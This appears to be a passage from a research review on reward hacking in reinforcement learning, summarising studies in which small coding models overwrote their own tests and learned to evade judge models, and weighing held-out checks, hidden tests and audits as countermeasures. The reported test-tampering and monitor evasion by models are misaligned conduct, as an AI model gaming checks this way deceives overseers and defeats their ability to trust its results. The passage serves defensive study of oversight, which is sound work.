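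In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small coding model that could overwrite its own tests, and penalized rollouts that a judge model flagged. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. With the penalty, 29% of hacks came with a written explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a judge. Simulated judges that were right only 70% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, suppressed hacking at least as well as the real judge, because the model could learn to exploit a consistent weakness but not random errors.

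Stronger penalties reduced hacking more but increased the risk of evasion, and no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance. In the runs examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second judge kept out of training is therefore not enough if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Hidden tests, logged actions and human audits are better candidates for a second check because they are likely to fail in different ways.

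Whether a detector keeps working after training may also depend on how the developer uses it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) replayed 553 labelled responses through models after training. Detectors built into the training loss no longer raised any alarms on whole responses, while those used only to adjust the reward still flagged nearly all the hacks. This is encouraging for methods like Dynalize, but the responses came from a fixed set, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors would catch new hacks the trained model had adopted.

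These experiments show that training can weaken a detector and that correcting one bias can do harm elsewhere. The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 35 billion parameters in the studies by Baldo, Lamparth and Wong, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain. None of the three studies fed the output of a slice discovery method back into training, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that penalizing discovered slices would have the same effect.

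Keeping some measurements out of the reward is useful whatever the size of the effect. The benchmarks in the Dynalize study revealed the decline because they were separate from the reward. Anthropic likewise never trained on the internal features it used to review its transcripts. A held-out measurement can still become less reliable if developers use it to choose among many checkpoints or penalties, because each choice favours versions that happen to benefit from the measurement's errors. It therefore helps to save one measurement for the final decision.

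Developers can also leave some of the findings out of the correction. With 20 confirmed behaviours, they might penalize 15 and only track how often the other five occur. If those five start increasing faster once the penalties take effect, the correction is probably shifting the problem to behaviours it doesn't penalize. But the reward model may keep reinforcing the five in the meantime, so they should be ones that do little harm.
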